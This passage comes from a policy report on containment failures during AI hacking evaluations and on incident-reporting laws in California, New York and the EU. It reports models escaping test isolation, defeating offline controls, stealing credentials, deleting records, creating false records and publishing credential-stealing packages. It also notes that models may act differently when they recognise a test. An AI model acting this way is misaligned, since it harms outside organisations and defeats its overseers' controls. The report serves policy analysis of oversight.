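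Standards can also specify results instead of particular precautions. For example, a standard could require that the newest model fail to escape in a long supervised trial. This test becomes more demanding as models improve, whereas a requirement to use a certain brand of monitor will quickly become outdated. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit faults, and to use AI systems as well as people to test the controls. They add that AI systems should do this only where exceeding their permitted scope could not harm critical systems.

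A model that recognises a trial of this kind may behave differently in it, and a model that cannot escape today may be able to after the developer gives it better tools. The vendor would therefore still need live monitoring after passing.

### The burden on small evaluators

Many of the costs of meeting a standard are fixed. If a secure network, monitoring software and an audit cost $300,000 a year, a vendor that runs 50 tests a year pays $6,000 per test, while a nonprofit that runs five pays $60,000. The nonprofit may stop testing even if its work is better than the vendor's.

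AISI's overhaul required several of its own teams and help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and its highest-risk evaluations stayed on hold for about two months. A nonprofit such as Apollo Research, with fewer than 25 employees, could not easily spare the people for similar work. Losing small evaluators would also leave more developers dependent on the same network.

Regulators could reduce this burden by matching the rules to the danger. An evaluator that only scores written answers does not need the same network as one that tests hacking. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities, which could reflect this difference. Among evaluators that run hacking tests, however, a small budget is a poor reason for weaker isolation, because a break-in does the same damage whoever ran the test.

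Small evaluators could share a secure facility. A developer could provide one, but might see the tests in advance or control how evaluators ran them. A public institute would be more independent, although one mistake there could expose outsiders to every evaluator's tests at once. Some nonprofits protect their independence by refusing payment from developers, so governments or philanthropists would have to cover those nonprofits' share of the cost.

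## Disclosure and incident-reporting mandates

A contract can require a vendor to tell its client about a containment failure, but it gives nobody else a right to know. A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a company to tell the victims, a regulator or the public. These three duties have different effects, and a law can impose one without the others.

### Telling victims, a regulator and the public

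An outside organization that learns of a break-in can replace stolen passwords, restore deleted records and warn its customers. It can also claim on its insurance or sue.

Suppose that in the worked vendor example, prompt notice cuts the loss a failure causes outsiders from $16 million to $10 million. A vendor that pays none of that loss would still spend $100,000 on containment, but outsiders' expected loss would fall from $1.6 million to $1 million a year.

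Under strict liability, victims who receive notice also learn whom to sue. If victims could trace only three in eight failures, the vendor would spend $300,000, and the total expected cost would be $1.2 million. If victims were notified of every failure, the vendor would spend about $390,000, and the total would fall to about $880,000.

A regulator can connect incidents that the companies involved see as unrelated. If two developers each report a break-in during a test with the same vendor, the regulator can warn the vendor's other clients. It can also give insurers anonymised figures on losses. But if it keeps the reports confidential, victims and buyers learn nothing from them.

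Public disclosure lets buyers know which vendors have failed. If publicity doubled the vendor's own loss from a failure to $4 million, the vendor would spend about $183,000 on containment, and its chance of a failure would fall from 10 per cent to 7.1 per cent. Publicity can also expose a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, so the victim should learn of the failure before the public does.

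### Why companies may keep quiet

Most tests end without a containment failure, so a vendor that hides one looks like a vendor that had none. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers know a seller has information about quality and could prove it, good sellers will reveal it and buyers will assume the worst of the rest. This argument fails when buyers do not know whether the seller has anything to reveal.

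When only the vendor and its client know about a failure, both may prefer to keep it quiet. Suppose announcing it would cost them a combined $2 million, and exposure by someone else would cost them $4 million. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, silence costs them $800,000 on average. Announcing the failure would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 50 per cent.

The developers in the Irregular cases eventually disclosed them, and Anthropic published its first findings within a week of identifying the break-ins. In another case, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that journalists linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. According to Martin, none of the companies involved in the first Irregular disclosures answered questions about whether victims were considering legal action or whether law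 enforcement had contacted them.

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". The known cases support this, but they can't show how many failures companies have not disclosed.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier developers as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a vendor that only tests other companies' models has no duty to report under the law.

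The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
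- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The Irregular break-ins do not fit the first three, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. They do not fit the fourth well either, because it covers deception "against the frontier developer". The models attacked third parties' systems, and they reached the internet through a connection that was already open, so they did not have to deceive their developers to get out.

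The Hugging Face case is closer, because OpenAI's models defeated controls meant to keep them offline. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the case against each element of the fourth category. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI or might just have used every available means of solving the task. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

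State officials agreed. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to the article, SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, gives a different reason but overstates an exclusion in SB 53, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit that deception. A hacking test measures whether a model can break into a target, so if a model deceived its developer during one and this showed a large enough increase in risk, the developer might still have to report it. If a model killed someone during a test, the exclusion would not apply.

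Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A vendor's discovery does not start either deadline. If Irregular had found the open connection first, the law would not have required it to tell anyone, including its clients.

### What New York requires

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 cases. It would not have covered the Irregular break-ins even if it had been in force. The act uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as California and also places the duty on frontier developers. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois's SB 315 defines critical safety incidents in the same way, according to Arnold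 and Llerena.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The second trigger prevents a developer from delaying its report by leaving its investigation unfinished.

If the laws had covered break-ins, Anthropic, which identified its first three on 24 July, would have had to report them by 27 July in New York and 8 August in California. It published its findings on 30 July. If Irregular told Google on 29 July, the day it told OpenAI, Google's deadlines would have been 1 August and 13 August. Google confirmed its cases on 18 September.

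But the public might not have learned anything sooner, because California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. A developer choosing a vendor could not tell from this information which vendor had failed.

The reports also contain little information. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not who ran the test, so the state could receive four reports about the same vendor without realising it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep.

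Members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state has to review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. A victim also has to know about a break-in to report it.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A vendor that only tests such a model is not its provider, so Article 55 does not require the vendor to report incidents.

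It is less clear whether the Irregular break-ins were serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition was written for finished AI systems and then applied to models unchanged. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects, which would exclude a damaged database.

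The fundamental rights category may matter more for the Irregular cases than it did for Hugging Face, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. One Claude model accessed personal data in January, and another downloaded user data in bulk. If the people whose data was involved were in the EU, a developer might have had to report the break-ins on that ground. Outsiders cannot check whether this applies because the developers have not named the victims.

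The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as cyberattacks, as serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, similarly requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds the courts.

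Even on that reading, the breach has to be serious. LawAI points to features of the Hugging Face case such as the models' escape from isolation, the involvement of hundreds of agents and the false records some of them created. None of these is known to have occurred in the Irregular cases. But models in those cases took credentials and deleted records, which could be serious for a small company. A cautious developer would report them, but one that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the breaches weren't serious enough.

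A developer might also argue that the Act does not apply to a model it has not released in the EU. This argument could exclude the internal research model in one of Anthropic's cases. LawAI notes that some writers think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, which would cover many models that vendors test before release.

The code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must describe the affected parties, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions, which is far more than California requires. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and developers that have not signed it are subject only to the Act's vaguer deadline.

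OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but LawAI reports that it did not tell the office about an incident in May that fell under the same rule. In that incident, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### The Irregular case under each rule

| Rule | Does the vendor have a duty? | Would the developers have had to report the break-ins? | Time limit | Who receives the report |
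|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Almost certainly not | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if life is at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Almost certainly not | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority if life is at risk |
| EU AI Act | No | Arguably, if the breach was serious and the Act covered the model | Without undue delay | AI Office |
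| EU code of practice | No | Arguably, for developers that signed | 2 to 15 days | AI Office |

None of these rules requires anyone to tell the victims. Data-breach notification laws don't solve this, because they generally place the duty to notify on the company that holds the data, which in the Irregular cases was the victim itself. If a model copied a victim's customer records, the victim might have to notify its customers, but it couldn't do so until somebody told it about the break-in.

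### Proposals to widen the rules

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked officials to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent cases. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations in November. They include expanded incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown, but are not yet law.

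LawAI has proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not it caused harm. This would clearly cover the Irregular break-ins. Developers would only have to recognise that an attack had happened, rather than make a judgment about catastrophic risk. The amendments would also let the state investigate, compel companies to hand over records, and send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness.

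GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, similarly recommends that reporting regimes cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and follow-up to make sure developers carry out repairs.

Both proposals concentrate on developers. That is reasonable for a model's behaviour, but the vendor may be the first to learn of a fault in its own network. A law could require the vendor to tell every affected client and the regulator, and require whichever company first identifies a victim to notify that victim. California could attach these duties to the registry created by its new AB 1405, which covers AI auditors that check compliance with state law. A vendor that only measures hacking ability may not count as an auditor, but lawmakers could extend the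 registry to such vendors.

Telling victims would cost little because the known break-ins in the Irregular cases involved at most nine organisations, whereas a retailer that loses its customer records may have to contact millions of people. But the malicious package on PyPI reached other systems whose owners would be harder to find.

### When reporting discourages looking

A developer that has to report what it finds may decide not to look. Suppose searching old transcripts costs $50,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a break-in, and that finding it would save the developer $1 million in future losses. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so the developer runs it. If the developer also had to report the break-in, at a cost of $600,000 in fines and bad publicity, the average cost of searching would rise to $110,000, and the search would no longer be worthwhile.

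Anthropic found its cases by searching for them. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, however, so a developer can avoid missing it by not searching its transcripts. LawAI proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. In the example, a penalty of more than $10,000 for not searching would make searching worthwhile again.

SB 53 has a similar weakness in its rules on internal use of AI models. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they carry out, but they choose how thorough those assessments are. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements, such a rule rewards a company for assessing less.

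Penalties for hiding a known failure have to be large if the chance of exposure is small. In the earlier example, announcing a failure costs the companies $2 million, while silence costs them $800,000 on average. A fine for concealment would have to reach $6 million before reporting became cheaper. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

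A smaller fine can work if reports are confidential. If a confidential report cost the companies only $900,000, they would report whenever the fine was above $500,000, because staying silent would then cost them more than $900,000 on average. The regulator would learn about more failures, but buyers would not hear about them.

### What data-breach laws achieved

Breach-notification laws are the closest test of whether forced disclosure works. American states adopted them at different times from 2003 onwards, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that didn't yet.

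Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity theft reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to study state data breach disclosure laws. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. States adopted the laws at different times, which makes it less likely that a national trend explains the result. However, victims do not report every theft, and many never learn how a thief got their details.

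The result also combines two effects. Customers who receive a notice can protect themselves, and companies that fear having to send one may improve their security. Raviv Murciano-Goroff studied the second effect more directly by tracking how up to date companies' web server software was as the laws took effect. Companies moved to newer software, but the improvement was modest. Server software is only one part of security, so companies may have made other improvements that he didn't measure.

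In the worked example, a 6.1 per cent reduction in the chance of a failure would lower it from 10 per cent to about 9.4 per cent and save about $110,000 a year. The gap between the vendor's choice and the social optimum costs $800,000 a year. A disclosure law that achieved this reduction would be worth having if it was cheap to follow, but most of the $800,000 loss would remain.

The effect on containment could be even smaller. A retailer that announces a breach may lose the customers it notifies, whereas the outsiders a vendor notifies were never going to hire it. But notice could do more to limit the harm than it does in consumer breaches, because a company can replace stolen credentials the day it learns of the theft, while a person usually can't replace a leaked identity number.

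### Confidential near-miss reports

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report dangerous situations, including their own mistakes, and NASA removes their identities before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

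One strength of the design is that the agency receiving the reports is not the one that punishes people. It also collects information from the many incidents in which nobody was hurt. Accidents go to a separate public investigation.

Insurers see too few break-ins to price the risk well, so reports of near misses in AI testing, such as an open connection that went unused, could help them. If there were 30 near misses for every containment failure, ten vendors that together had one failure every three years would produce about ten reports a year. Insurers would still need to know how often each type of near miss leads to a break-in, which they cannot work out from voluntary reports because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported.

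*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries to draw lessons for AI in the United States. It treats reporters' anonymity, enforcement and the level of harm that triggers a report as separate choices. A law could therefore require named reports of break-ins and accept confidential reports of near misses.

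Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a few vendors that run hacking tests for frontier developers. A notice describing one fault that affected four developers would have identified Irregular to most people in the field. The agency receiving the reports could publish the technical lesson, such as a new way for models to reach the internet, and leave out the number of clients and the type of test.

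Confidential reporting also leaves buyers and victims uninformed. A careless vendor could report ten near misses and keep its reputation, and an outside organization would not learn that a model had entered its database. If a model breaks into a real system, the vendor should therefore tell the victim directly, even if the regulator keeps the report confidential.

LawAI suggests that the EU could offer developers a safe harbour for reporting, like the one in aviation, or, more modestly, promise to treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Waiving fines would make vendors and developers more willing to report, and it need not cancel victims' claims for damages.
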